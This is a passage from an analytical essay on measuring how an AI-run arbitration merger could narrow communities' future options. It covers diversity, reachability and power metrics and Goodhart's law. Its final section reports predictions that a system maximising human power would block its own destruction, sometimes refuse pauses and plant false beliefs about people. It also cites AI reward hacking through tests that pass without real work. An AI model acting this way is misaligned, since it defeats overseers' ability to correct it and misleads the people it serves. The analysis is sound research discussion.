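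Karni and Vierø's rule applies only after the discovery, whereas the communities have to decide about the merger before it.

### Reserving a probability for the unlisted

An assessor can prepare for discoveries by setting aside some probability for "none of the above". Karni and Vierø (2014), in *Awareness of Unawareness*, give this outcome its own probability and a value that reflects how much a person fears or welcomes the unknown. In their example, each of two medicines may succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. Each medicine might also have a long-term side effect that nobody can yet describe, and adding this third outcome raises the number of combinations to nine.

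Philosophers disagree about whether a catch-all entry such as "none of the above" has a clear meaning. Steele and Stefánsson argue that nobody can form an idea of all the other ways the world might be, because that would require some grasp of the complete set. De Canson defends catch-all entries in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*. An assessor doesn't need to settle the dispute, because even Steele and Stefánsson accept a more modest entry for possibilities that people suspect they have left out.

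People's choices can reveal what they expect from unlisted possibilities. Suppose an assembly believes there is a 90% chance that its list includes what will happen, and that merging would bring an average gain of 10 over not merging in the listed cases. If the assembly still votes against the merger, it must expect an average loss of more than 90 in the unlisted cases, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 90 = 0. That expectation may be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

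Past experience gives a better basis for the size of the reserve. An assessor could find old forecasts of what would follow when courts merged and compare them with the arrangements that people seriously tried to set up in the next twenty years. If 15 of 50 such arrangements were missing from the forecasts, 30% would be a reasonable reserve. That figure would still be a rough guess, because nobody has experience of AI systems merging the laws of whole communities.

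Old forecasts might also show a consistent bias. Steele and Stefánsson argue that people who can predict which way a discovery will, on average, move their beliefs should move them that way now. Suppose assessors who extended their lists after earlier mergers usually found that the measured loss rose by about a fifth. The assessor of a new merger with a score of 0.15 should report about 0.18.

The reserve need not shrink as people make discoveries. Karni and Vierø observe that each newly mapped region of the Earth left less to explore, while the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions that nobody had known to ask. New moral ideas may be more like the DNA discovery. For example, once people accept that animals have rights, they can ask whether rivers or AI systems do too.

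### Measuring where new options come from

Societies already prepare for unforeseen events without listing them. Dekel and colleagues point out that contracts often assign broad rights to make decisions instead of specifying every action, and that drafters leave constitutions vague on purpose so that later generations can adapt them. Similarly, an assessor can measure the conditions in which people develop and try out new values without listing those values.

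Five such sources seem especially important. People need free speech and association to criticise a rule and find others who agree. Exit, the freedom to leave for another community or service, lets them live differently without first persuading a majority. Education shows them that rules can differ. Archives preserve old ideas that people can revive or combine, and experiments show how a new rule works in practice.

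The table gives invented forecasts of these sources for three possible decisions. In the third, the operator merges the rulebooks but opens all the old rulings to the public and lets each district try new rules.

| Source | What the assessor counts | Four rulebooks | Merger | Merger with open archive and local trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech and association | Independent groups that publish criticism of rulings | 25 | 8 | 20 |
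| Exit | Families a year who take a dispute to a different service | 300 | 20 | 60 |
| Education | Trainees a year who study more than one rulebook | 30 | 5 | 15 |
| Archives | Share of past rulings that anyone can read | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Experiment | New rules that at least one district tries per decade | 4 | 1 | 8 |

The plain merger weakens all five. It makes experiments less likely because fewer groups can independently decide to try something new. If each rulebook's managers have a 10% chance of trying a new rule in any year, the chance of at least one trial in ten years is 98.5% with four rulebooks and 65% with one. A failed trial also does less harm when it affects only one community.

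These counts are only indirect evidence. Nobody has shown how many new moral ideas an additional archive or trial produces, and some dissidents have developed new ideas under heavy censorship. The choice of sources also isn't neutral. Members of community D might object that easy exit breaks up the families their way of life depends on, and that a measure that rewards exit favours liberal communities. An assessor can partly answer this objection by showing each count separately, so D's assembly can ignore the exit row and see whether the comparison changes.

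### Whether the unknown can rank two actions

If there could be any number of unlisted possibilities, of any importance, they might outweigh everything on the list, and no comparison between two actions would be reliable. DiGiovanni (2025) argues similarly in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people who want to do the most good overall can't compare their strategies once they account for outcomes they haven't conceived of.

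In the reachability scores, the merger's average loss over the six listed arrangements is 0.15. Suppose that merging only the filing deadlines has an average loss of 0.01, and that the assessor gives unlisted arrangements 20% of the weight. Their average loss could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so the merger's total score lies between 0.12 and 0.32, and the score for merging only the deadlines lies between 0.008 and 0.208. These ranges overlap, so the assessor can't tell from the scores alone which action narrows the future more.

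But the two unknown losses are related. The merger weakens every known source of new options, while merging the deadlines affects none of them, so the merger can reasonably be expected to cause at least as large a loss among the unlisted arrangements. If it does, its total score is higher by at least 0.8 × (0.15 − 0.01) = 0.112, whatever the two unknown losses are. A larger reserve would reduce that minimum difference but couldn't reverse the ranking.

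DiGiovanni could reply that there may also be unknown sources. Bringing four communities into one service might lead families to compare their customs and think of rules that none of them would have found alone. A sceptic who demands certainty will therefore not accept the ranking. But the communities could test for this effect in a few mixed hearings, and until somebody finds it, the known sources are the best evidence available. The assessor also has an easier task than DiGiovanni's altruists, because ranking actions by how much they narrow the future doesn't require knowing whether the lost options would have been good.

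The argument works only when one action is at least as good as the other for every source. By that standard, adding an open archive and local trials clearly improves the merger. The improved merger has better archives and more experiments than keeping four rulebooks, but less criticism, exit and education. The argument therefore can't rank these two options, and an assessor should say so instead of inventing weights to rank them.

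### Varying the list and recording the gaps

Some gaps are easy to fill. Dekel and colleagues think that people who write contracts could usually include the contingencies they miss if they took enough time. So two teams could list possible arrangements separately and compare the results. If one team lists 12, the other lists 10, and 6 appear on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about 4 are probably still missing. The estimate will be too low if the teams think alike, so one of them should include people from community D. Even then, the estimate covers only arrangements that such teams could think of today.

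The assessor should then recalculate the score using lists that include different arrangements but divide them equally finely. Leaving out one of the six arrangements at a time gives scores between 0.10 and 0.18 for the merger, compared with 0.15 for the full list. Adding the panels of relatives, whose reachability is 0.7 without the merger and 0.1 with it, would raise the score to 0.21. The assessor would then report the merger's loss as 0.15, with a range from 0.10 to 0.21.

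The report should also list the arrangements the teams considered but left out, with a reason for each, for example that it seemed too unlikely or that nobody could estimate its chances. When a new arrangement appears years later, a reviewer can then check whether the teams had rejected it or had never thought of it. Only those they never thought of should count towards the reserve in the next assessment.

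## Combining the measurements into a judgement

Each measure produces its own figure, usually with a range. A regulator may have to choose between designs that do well on different measures, and so decide how much of one loss to accept in order to avoid another. An assessor makes the same kind of decision within a single measure whenever they add up losses over many options, people or years.

### Combining different measures

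Suppose the operator proposes two designs for a merged service, and the assessor scores each design's diversity, reachability and reversibility as a share of what the comparison case would keep. Reversibility here is the chance that the communities could restore today's rules within a fixed budget. Design X keeps 0.9 of both diversity and reachability, but only 0.2 of reversibility because it overwrites the old case files. Design Y keeps 0.6 of all three.

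| Rule | Design X | Design Y | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.67 | 0.60 | X |
| Geometric mean | 0.55 | 0.60 | Y |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.60 | Y |

With the average, a gain of 0.1 on one measure always offsets a loss of 0.1 on another, however low the second score already is. Design X could lose the rest of its reversibility and still tie with Y, because (0.9 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.60. With the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, doubling one score offsets halving another. A loss of a given size therefore matters more when the score is already low, and a zero on any measure gives a zero overall. The minimum is the lowest of the three scores, so higher scores on the other measures can't make up for it. X would get the same 0.20 if its diversity and reachability also fell to 0.2.

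Averaging the scores for foreclosure is hard to defend when one score is very low. Diversity helps a society correct its mistakes only if people can still change course, so a design's diversity is less useful if nobody can undo the design.

The result also depends on how each measure is scaled. Tripling every reversibility score would put Y ahead on the average but wouldn't change the ranking by geometric mean. The minimum makes sense only if keeping 0.6 of diversity is as good as keeping 0.6 of reversibility, which nobody has shown. The measures also overlap. Overwriting the files lowers both reachability and reversibility, so every rule that combines them counts some of the damage twice.

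An assessor can avoid weights by reporting the whole profile and ranking one design above another only if it is at least as good on every measure. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, considers this rule for comparing sets of options by both number and quality, and expects it to leave a tolerable number of pairs unranked because number and quality usually rise together. The rule cannot rank X and Y, but the operator can see from the profile what to fix. If X kept an archive that raised its reversibility to 0.7, it would beat Y on every measure.

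If someone must choose between X and Y without changing either, the assessor can report the weight at which the preferred design changes. On a weighted average, X is better as long as reversibility gets less than about 43% of the weight. The four assemblies can debate that figure more easily than a bare score of 0.67. A regulator who needs a fixed rule could instead set a floor of 0.5 on every measure and average only the designs that pass, which would exclude X. The drawback of a floor is that a small difference, such as 0.49 versus 0.51, can decide whether a design is excluded.

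### Why plausible axioms lead to counting

The merger's reachability score of 0.15 gave six arrangements equal weight. A well-known theorem seems to support this. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms for ranking menus by the freedom they give:

- Any two menus with a single option each give the same freedom, since neither offers a choice.
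- A menu of two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing one that they share, doesn't change their ranking.

Together these imply that only the number of options matters. To see why, compare a menu of A's and D's rulebooks with a menu of B's and C's. A's rulebook alone ties with B's alone, so adding D's to both shows that {A, D} ties with {B, D}. D's alone ties with C's alone, so adding B's to both shows that {B, D} ties with {B, C}. Therefore {A, D} ties with {B, C}, and the same reasoning applies to any two menus of equal size. Two options beat one, so adding another option to both menus shows that three beat two, and so on.

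By this standard, five lightly edited copies of A's rulebook give more freedom than the four communities' real ones.

Foster weakens the axioms to find out which one is responsible for ranking menus by counting their options. If adding a second option only has to avoid reducing freedom, one other ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If the axiom about shared options covers adding them but not removing them, an assessor may also stop counting at some number, so that, for example, all menus with at least three options tie. Otherwise, the assessor still ranks menus by counting. The axiom responsible is therefore the one that treats all single options alike. Foster finds it natural for an assessor who can't tell the options apart, but hard to justify for one who knows how people rank them.

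Relative reachability also counts options, but it counts an arrangement with a reachability of 0.6 as 0.6 of an option. Splitting one arrangement into variants therefore changes the score.

### Weighting options by difference

One approach is to give less credit for options that resemble each other. *On Diversity* (Weitzman, 1992) calculates the value of a collection from the distances between its members. In the simplest version, each new member increases the value by its distance from the nearest existing member.

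The total can depend on the order in which one adds the members. Suppose rulebook B lies halfway between rulebooks A and C, which are 2 apart. Starting from A, adding B and then C contributes 1 + 1 = 2, while adding C and then B contributes 2 + 1 = 3. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, explain that the order is irrelevant only if the two largest distances among any three members are always equal, as they are in an evolutionary tree. Value systems borrow from each other too much to form a neat tree. Weitzman's more general formula can make a new member worth more in a larger collection than in a smaller one, which seems backwards.

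*A Theory of Diversity* (Nehring and Puppe, 2002) bases its measure on features instead. It gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of all features that at least one member of a collection has, counting each feature once. If whales and rhinos are the only mammals in a collection, the feature "being a mammal" is lost only when both are gone.

Suppose joint custody, which A and B share, has a weight of 4. A role for grandparents, found only in D, has a weight of 5, and A, B and C each have other unique provisions with a combined weight of 2. The four rulebooks have a total weight of 4 + 5 + 6 = 15. Losing only A's or only B's rulebook reduces the total by 2, losing both reduces it by 8, and losing D's reduces it by 5. An assessor who looked at A's and B's rulebooks separately would conclude that each was nearly redundant and miss half the loss from losing both.

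Setting the weights takes much more work than measuring distances. Among 20 rulebooks there are more than a million groups that might share a feature, but at most 380 distances to measure. Distances alone can miss something important, though. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example that fits rulebooks well. Describe each rulebook by its answers to four yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

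- 0000, 0011, 1010, 0110
- 0000, 0011, 1010, 1001

In both lists, any two rulebooks differ on exactly two answers, so every index based only on pairwise distances gives the lists the same score. That includes the effective number adjusted for similarity, if equal numbers of people hold each rulebook. But if the second question is whether grandparents may seek custody, one rulebook in the upper list allows it and none in the lower list does. An assessor should therefore also check, for each question, whether all surviving value systems give the same answer.

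### Weighting options by worth

Economists traditionally value a menu by its best option. This makes sense for a family whose preferences are known and fixed, but we can't assume either when measuring how values change.

A measure that combines the quality of the best option with the number of options can reverse its ranking of two menus when the same option is added to both. In an example from Foster, the measure is the average of the two figures. One menu has three options and a best score of 7, so its average is 5. Another has four options and a best score of 5, so its average is 4.5. Adding an option that scores 8 to both menus raises their averages to 6 and 6.5, which puts the second menu ahead.

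A better approach ranks one menu above another only if its best option is at least as good under every preference that people might come to have. If every preference is possible, one menu ranks above another only when it contains all of the other's options and more. To rank all menus, the economist Kenneth Arrow gave each possible preference a probability and averaged the value of a menu's best option across these preferences, which in effect adds probabilities to Kreps's formula for flexibility.

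Foster notes that Arrow's method can reduce to counting options when every possible preference is equally likely. Counting therefore relies on a strong assumption about what people will want. An assessor will usually know that some preferences are more likely than others, and should spread the probabilities more widely than today's preferences without making them all equal.

### Whether losing a repugnant option is a loss

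Suppose a constitutional ban lowers the chance of bringing back slavery from 0.2 to 0, and the merger lowers the chance of "D's rules for everyone" from 0.1 to 0. If both outcomes have equal weight, the ban narrows the future twice as much as this effect of the merger does.

This should arguably count as a loss, because a measure of narrowing is supposed to describe what has become impossible. People can decide separately whether they are glad of it. Assessors who give no weight to whatever they find repugnant will build their own values into the measure. Confident majorities once found religious toleration repugnant, and some families in A may feel the same way about D's custody rule today.

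The argument against counting every lost option as damage is that options matter because of what people could do with them. Foster cites the economist Amartya Sen, who defines capabilities as real freedoms to achieve what people "value and have reason to value". The option of returning to slavery does not meet that definition. A regulator who treated the abolition of slavery as damage would have to weigh that damage against the benefits of abolition, which is absurd.

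A narrower test avoids most of this disagreement. An option fails the test if ruling it out leaves people with more choices overall. Slavery fails because it would take nearly every choice away from the people enslaved, and an assessor can reach that result by counting everyone's options over time, without relying on moral disgust. D's custody rule would pass even if it offended everyone in A. Some vile options would also pass because they take choices from nobody, and the assessor should count the loss of those options but give it zero weight. The assessor should publish the narrowing score both with and without the options that fail the test, and name those options.

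### From one person's goals to a population

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham, contains the most complete proposal for adding up choices across people and over time. They designed it as an objective for AI systems to pursue and predict some unwanted side effects from that use, but an assessor can also use it to score a forecast.

The calculation starts with how well one person could attain one goal, where a goal is any set of states the person might want:

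C = E[γᴺ]

N is the number of steps until the person reaches the goal, and γ is a discount, as in the reachability formula. Reachability assumes the best possible plan, while C uses a model of what people would really do if they had that goal, including their mistakes. The axioms require C to be 1 for a goal already reached and 0 for one that is out of reach. In all other cases, C may depend only on the probabilities of what happens next. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest.

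A person's individual power combines C over all their possible goals g:

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The axioms treat all goals alike, much as Pattanaik and Xu treat all single options alike. Under another axiom, a person has more power when choosing between two certain outcomes than between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting ζ to 2. The logarithm follows from the axiom that a person's power in two unrelated areas of life should add up.

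As with empowerment, a family that is sure it can live under any of four rulebooks has 2 bits of power. If, after the merger, it can be sure only of the merged rules and has a 0.2 chance of getting each of three others, the sum is 1 + 3 × 0.2² = 1.12, and its power falls to 0.16 bits.

The next formula combines the power of everyone in the population:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to the sum, a term that is large for people with little power and close to zero for people with a lot. This form follows mainly from three axioms. Adding a person with unlimited power should leave the total unchanged, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one should raise the total, and delaying everybody's goals equally should not change how two situations rank. The *inequality parameter* ξ sets how much more the weakest people count.

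The last step covers the long run:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵣᵏ 2^(−ηPₖ))^ρ]

Pₖ is the population's total k steps from now, and γᵣ discounts later steps. The axioms allow three forms for combining periods and three for combining uncertain outcomes. Heitzig and Potham chose the forms in which L falls when power is uneven over time (η above 0) or uncertain (ρ above 0), because they want AI systems to avoid unevenness and uncertainty in power.

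The axioms constrain the formulas, but they aren't evidence that the result matches what people care about. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) tested an earlier version of the formulas in a small gridworld. In all five training runs, a software robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way. The gridworld had only one person, so the test didn't cover the rule for combining measurements across people.

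That rule needs a correction before anyone uses it on a society, because every extra person adds to the sum and so lowers P. With ξ at 1, P is 1 for one person with 1 bit, but 0 for two people with 1 bit each. When two forecasts differ in the number of births, the assessor should divide each forecast's sum by its number of people.

### How much protection the smallest community gets

Suppose two people have 1 bit each, meaning a choice between two options, and a change takes away one person's choice. With ξ at 1, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 before the change. Afterwards, the person without a choice adds 1, and the other adds more than 0, however powerful they become. The sum is now greater than 1, so P has fallen no matter how much the other person gained.

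The same holds for up to 2^ξ − 1 others, if they also start with 1 bit. The protection against a whole group losing its choice is absolute if the group makes up at least 1/2^ξ of the population.

| Inequality parameter ξ | Others whose gains can never make up for one person's loss | Smallest group with absolute protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% of the population |
| 2 | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 7 | 12.5% |
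| 4 | 15 | 6.25% |

By contrast, a plain sum of bits gives no such protection, because an action that takes one bit from one person and gives two to another raises the sum.

Community D has 10% of the people, so even setting ξ to 3 doesn't fully protect it. Suppose everyone starts with 1 bit of choice, equivalent to 2 equally attainable options, and the merger leaves D's families with 0 bits. If ξ is 1, the merger breaks even when everyone else's choice grows to the equivalent of 2.25 options. If ξ is 3, they need about 3.3 options. To rule out the merger whatever others gain, ξ itself must be above about 3.3, or above 6.6 if D's share had already fallen to 1%. The protection weakens as the community shrinks, even if earlier decisions by the same operator caused the shrinkage.

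The rule applies at any level of power, although Heitzig and Potham describe it as protecting a person's last bit of choice, because adding 20 bits to everyone leaves every ranking unchanged. With ξ at 1, no gain to one equally powerful person can offset halving someone's options. Smaller losses are easier to offset. In the earlier version, when two people have the same large number of options, giving one of them two more compensates for taking one from the other. If the person who gains starts with twice as many options as the person who loses one, it takes five more.

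#### Can one person block a change that benefits many?

Even such strong protection hardly gives a single person a veto in a large population of equals. With ξ at 1 and 100 people who have 1 bit each, one person's loss is outweighed if the other 99 each gain about 0.015 bits.

The objection is stronger when the others are already well off. Suppose they have eight options each and ξ is 3. Each of them adds only 1/512 to the sum, while one person's loss of a last choice increases the sum by 7/8. No gain to 448 such people, however large, could make up for that loss. With ξ at 1, the same is true of gains to 4 people.

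Heitzig and Potham accept that this may seem extreme, but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights, the idea that some choices belong to a person regardless of what others would gain. This defence is convincing for a choice such as whether to leave a community, but weaker for a choice between two filing dates. The formula treats both choices the same way because it gives every goal equal weight.

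A veto also matters less if the people who gain can provide a substitute. Under the formula, the merger could go ahead if the operator paid for a small separate service that preserved the choice of D's families. A high value of ξ seems right when no such substitute exists and the loss is permanent. Otherwise, the assessor can report the value of ξ at which the verdict changes. In the example above, if the merger raised everyone else's choice to three options, it would raise P when ξ is 2 and lower it when ξ is 3.

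### Groups as well as individuals

Some goals require a group. A family in D can't run a court or keep a legal tradition alive on its own, so a sum of individual power can miss the loss of D's court. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that measures the power of every possible group by how well its members could attain shared goals together, then combines the results.

Ten thousand families could form far too many groups to count, so an assessor would have to choose which ones to include. If each of the four communities counts as one party and each starts with 1 bit, a parameter of 2 is enough to protect D against any gains to the other three. That protection doesn't weaken as D shrinks, but a community with three surviving members then counts as much as one with thousands.

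A group can also gain power by reducing its members' power. Leaders who stop families from leaving make D's rules more likely to survive, but they also give those families fewer choices. The assessor should therefore report the power of communities and of individuals side by side, because adding them together could hide the families' loss behind the leaders' gain.

### Later generations

Heitzig and Potham combine people within each period first and then combine the periods, so the long-run score depends only on how unequal each period is. A society in which A's and D's families take turns having less choice gets the same score as one in which D's families always have less, which is a serious fault in a measure of foreclosure. Their appendix describes the opposite order, which combines each person's whole life before comparing people. With suitable parameters, this order gives the society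 with a permanent underclass a worse score.

Discounting is a separate problem. One of their axioms is that having power sooner is better, so the discount factor γᵣ must be below 1. Without this axiom, their model could weight all periods equally, because its time horizon is finite. The axiom suits one impatient person better than a series of generations.

Nehring and Puppe use a choice between saving two species to show how much the discount rate can matter. One is a rhinoceros species, and the other lives in only one place but still has a fair number of distant relatives. Saving the second species adds more diversity at first. But all rhino species are endangered, so the expected benefit of saving one grows as the others become more likely to die out. A low discount rate gives more weight to this later benefit and so favours the rhino. In the same way, D's custody rule may seem expendable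 while a similar tradition survives abroad, but become irreplaceable if that tradition disappears.

Heitzig and Potham suggest turning the long-run score into a decision by forbidding any action that would leave expected long-run power lower than if present power continued unchanged. Suppose the merger improves the yearly term in their formula by a fixed amount for ten years, and worsens it by the same amount every year from year 50 on. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the gains total 8.0 times that amount and the losses 1.5 times, so the rule permits the merger. With a factor of 0.99, the gains total 9.6 times that amount and the losses 60.5 times, so the rule forbids it.

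## Testing the measures and guarding them against gaming

A regulator who permits or forbids a merger because of a score assumes that the score tracks foreclosure. It may never have done so, or it may have stopped once operators had a reason to improve their scores. Few researchers have checked whether the measures work at all, but economists and computer scientists know much more about how measures fail when they become targets.

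### Toy worlds

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) lists four checks for tests of the values that a language model expresses: whether the results seem reasonable, match other results, contain anomalies, and fit the hypothesis behind the test. These checks also suit measures of foreclosure, but a measure could pass all four and still be wrong, because none compares the result with a known correct answer.

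In a toy world, the modeller knows the truth. Most of the testing so far has been of this kind. The gridworlds for relative reachability and attainable utility each contained a known side effect, such as a crate stuck in a corner, and the researchers checked whether a penalty prevented it. But nobody in those grids had values that could change. A closer test would plant actions with known effects in a simulated society and see which measures respond. Going by their definitions, the four families should respond like this:

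| Planted action | Forecloses anything? | Diversity | Reachability | Recovery time | Reversal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operator overwrites the old case files | Yes | No change at first | Falls | No change | Rises |
| Families freely come to agree, and every rulebook stays available | No | Falls | No change | No change | Little change |
| A law binds all children to their parents' rulebook | Yes | No change | Falls | No change | Rises |
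| Assistants keep repeating their users' old views | Partly, by delay | No change | No change | Rises | No change |

The diversity measure would be wrong in all four cases, though they are hard cases for it. The reachability measure would be wrong only in the last. These are predictions, because nobody seems to have run such a test.

Even a good result would depend on the modeller's assumptions about how values change, and the measure may share those assumptions. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) raises a similar problem about the extreme version of Goodhart's law. Many papers study the law, but the ones reviewed there don't address which models would be informative about a real catastrophe.

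### Past cases

A back-test would apply a measure to old decisions, such as past mergers of courts. An assessor could score each merger using only what people knew at the time, then check whether later attempts to separate the courts succeeded. The published experiments on reachability and empowerment include nothing like this. The closest work is the disputed research on whether scores for amendment rules predict how often constitutions change.

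As with historical frequencies, there are few cases, and the record doesn't show whether people could have reversed a merger that nobody tried to reverse. People mostly try when they expect to succeed, so recorded attempts aren't typical. Assessors who know the outcome will also tend to judge that it was likely. Removing names and dates helps with human assessors, but a language model was probably trained on accounts of the history and may recognise the case anyway. With only 20 mergers that people reversed and 20 that they tried and failed to reverse, a measure that ranked 75% of the pairs correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

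### Agreement between raters and between measures

These measures rely heavily on judgement, such as deciding how similar two rulebooks are, so two people should make each judgement separately. Their raw agreement can be misleading because some of it occurs by chance. Suppose two assessors decide whether each of 100 actions narrows the future, and agree on 80. If each says yes 80% of the time, they would agree on about 68 by chance. They therefore agreed on 12 more than expected, out of a possible 32, or 38%, which is poor.

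Assessors who use a language model as a rater should also vary the wording of their questions. In 2022, Johnson asked LaMDA, a Google language model, nearly equivalent questions about family, and changing "not important" to "unimportant" changed its answers. No study of foreclosure seems to have reported agreement between raters, and high agreement would not prove much if all the raters came from community A.

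There is slightly more evidence on whether the measures agree. In tests by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, empowerment and a related measure often disagreed about which state was best, and the indices of constitutional rigidity also agreed poorly with one another. Low agreement between diversity and reversal cost would not be a concern, because they measure different things. But if one team uses expert judgement and another uses history to estimate D's chance of restoring its rulebook, and their estimates differ widely, at least one method is failing.

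### Four ways a target goes wrong

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) gives an example from French colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats, which kept breeding and supplied more tails.

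Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, and each can spoil a measure of foreclosure.

*Regressional* failure can happen without dishonesty. A score is the true value plus an error, so the option with the best score usually has an error in its favour. Suppose an operator compares 20 merger designs to find the one with the lowest reversal cost over ten years. Their true costs average 50 with a typical spread of 10, and the estimates have a typical error of 10. The design with the lowest estimate will appear to cost about 24 but will actually cost about 37.

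Some of that error comes from the ten-year horizon. If the licence for D's old software runs out in year eleven, the design looks cheap over ten years. A contest judged at ten years therefore favours designs that push costs beyond that date. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this kind of failure as unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat because a statistician can correct for it, in this case by halving the apparent saving. But this requires knowing how large the errors are, and nobody knows the costs after year ten.

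*Extremal* failure occurs when selecting on a measure leads to cases where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Suppose the regulator forbids any action with an average reachability loss above 0.10. That rules out the merger, at 0.15, and permits merging the filing deadlines, at 0.01. Lowering the limit to zero would forbid merging the deadlines and nearly every other reform, because almost every change closes off some option. Each refusal would score zero because the comparison case is inaction, yet the communities would gradually lose the ability to change anything.

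Lindner and colleagues describe the same problem for software agents. When small actions have large effects, a strong penalty on change makes the agent do nothing, and a penalty weak enough to let it act may also let it do damage. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

In *causal* failure, somebody changes the measure without changing what it used to indicate. A written right to use D's rulebook normally comes with arbitrators who know it, because a community that maintains its own court has both. The operator could add the right to the merged service's terms without training anybody, which would leave D's rules reachable only on paper. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives a parallel from programming. Good programmers write tests, but an AI system told to add tests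 can write ones that pass without improving the program.

*Adversarial* failure involves somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's. Suppose the operator has to keep the effective number high. With the merger, that number is 1.36 at order 2. If the operator offers A's rules in ten slightly different versions, each with a tenth of A's followers, it rises to 11.9, far above the 2.74 forecast without the merger. Rating the versions as 0.95 similar to one another lowers it to 1.43. The operator might then pay people to register as followers of creeds that a language model has written to differ on every survey question.

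*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to these categories on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be useful and that Goodhart's original remark doesn't seem to be about regressional failure. Manheim and Garrabrant themselves say that the four often occur together. The categories are still useful to a regulator because they call for different remedies, since better statistics will correct for a lucky error but not for a paid follower.

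### When does aiming at a proxy do harm?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that optimising a proxy more strongly doesn't always make the real outcome worse. The effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the setting. A correlation found while nobody was aiming at the score is therefore only limited evidence that the proxy will work as a target, so the proxy needs testing under the optimisation pressure it will face in use.

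*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if very large errors in a proxy are common enough, pushing its score up can become useless or even harmful. The proof assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops that assumption and works out two cases.

In the case Majka and El-Mhamdi call benign, the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, and the goal varies more than the error. Among the highest scorers, the correlation between score and goal shrinks towards zero, but the goal keeps rising with the score. If the error is independent of the goal and has a quarter of the goal's variance, each extra point of score still brings 0.8 points of the goal. In the other case, huge errors are fairly common and tend to occur where the goal is low, so pushing up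 the score drives the goal towards its minimum. For one choice of parameters, doubling the required score cuts the expected goal to a quarter of its previous value.

Sampling error in a survey of values is probably benign, because a decent sample limits how large the error can be. Machine-made creeds seem more likely to be harmful, because software can easily produce thousands of them and operators have more reason to do so the more they have to hide.

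Other recent theoretical results are less encouraging about powerful optimisers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. Any score for foreclosure will leave out a great deal, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) reports a proof by Wang and Huang that an agent optimising a finite set of measures must neglect the qualities those measures leave out.

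Experience with language models is consistent with this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs unlike those the evaluator learned from, where superficial features dominate the score. In one dataset, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* counts 2,243 runs where the AI system's work passed the automatic checker but lacked substance.

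#### Watching for the break

*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of AI models for legal reasoning, proposes two warning signs. One is the correlation between proxy and true reward over a recent window, which should be near 1 and drifts towards zero or below when the proxy fails. The benign case shows that this can be a false alarm, since the correlation may vanish while the goal still improves. The other sign is more informative:

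gap = rise in proxy − α × rise in true reward

Here α is how much the proxy rose for each unit of true reward during an early period, when the researchers assume the two moved together. For the arbitration service, the true reward might be the share of rehearsals in which staff restore D's rulebook. If the reachability score first rises by 2 points for every point of rehearsal success, and later rises by 10 points while success rises by 1, the gap is 10 − 2 × 1 = 8. Rehearsals are expensive, but a sample of districts would be enough to detect a gap that large.

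### What an AI system might do to raise human power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is unusual in predicting how a system would behave if it pursued the paper's own objective. Some predictions are reassuring. A system that raised Heitzig and Potham's long-term score would ask people to confirm commands they might have given by mistake, and would commit itself in advance so that people could plan around it.

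The system would also usually let people pause it but stop them from destroying it, because destruction would end its help permanently. Heitzig and Potham derive this from a model of one person who has a pause button and a destroy button, and a system that can disable both. In a numerical example, the person has 100 bits of power with the system's help and 90 without. The system disables the destroy button unless destruction is already very unlikely. It leaves the pause button working only if the person's chance of pressing it at each step is below about one in eleven.

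Their approximate formula implies that the limit falls as people become more dependent. If its help were worth 20 bits instead of 10, the system would tolerate pauses only if their chance was below about one in twenty. An arbitration service that had let every human arbitrator's skills decay would therefore have more reason to refuse a pause. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume that it may break down at any moment, which would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it.

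The system might also give people false expectations about each other. It could do this where accurate beliefs would leave everyone worse off, as when two groups would cooperate only if each wrongly believed the other was certain to cooperate. For example, the arbitration service might tell families in A that D's families always honour settlements. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for the difference between what people believe about others' behaviour and what the system predicts. The system could also gain power faster than people do, for example by making discoveries that only it can understand.

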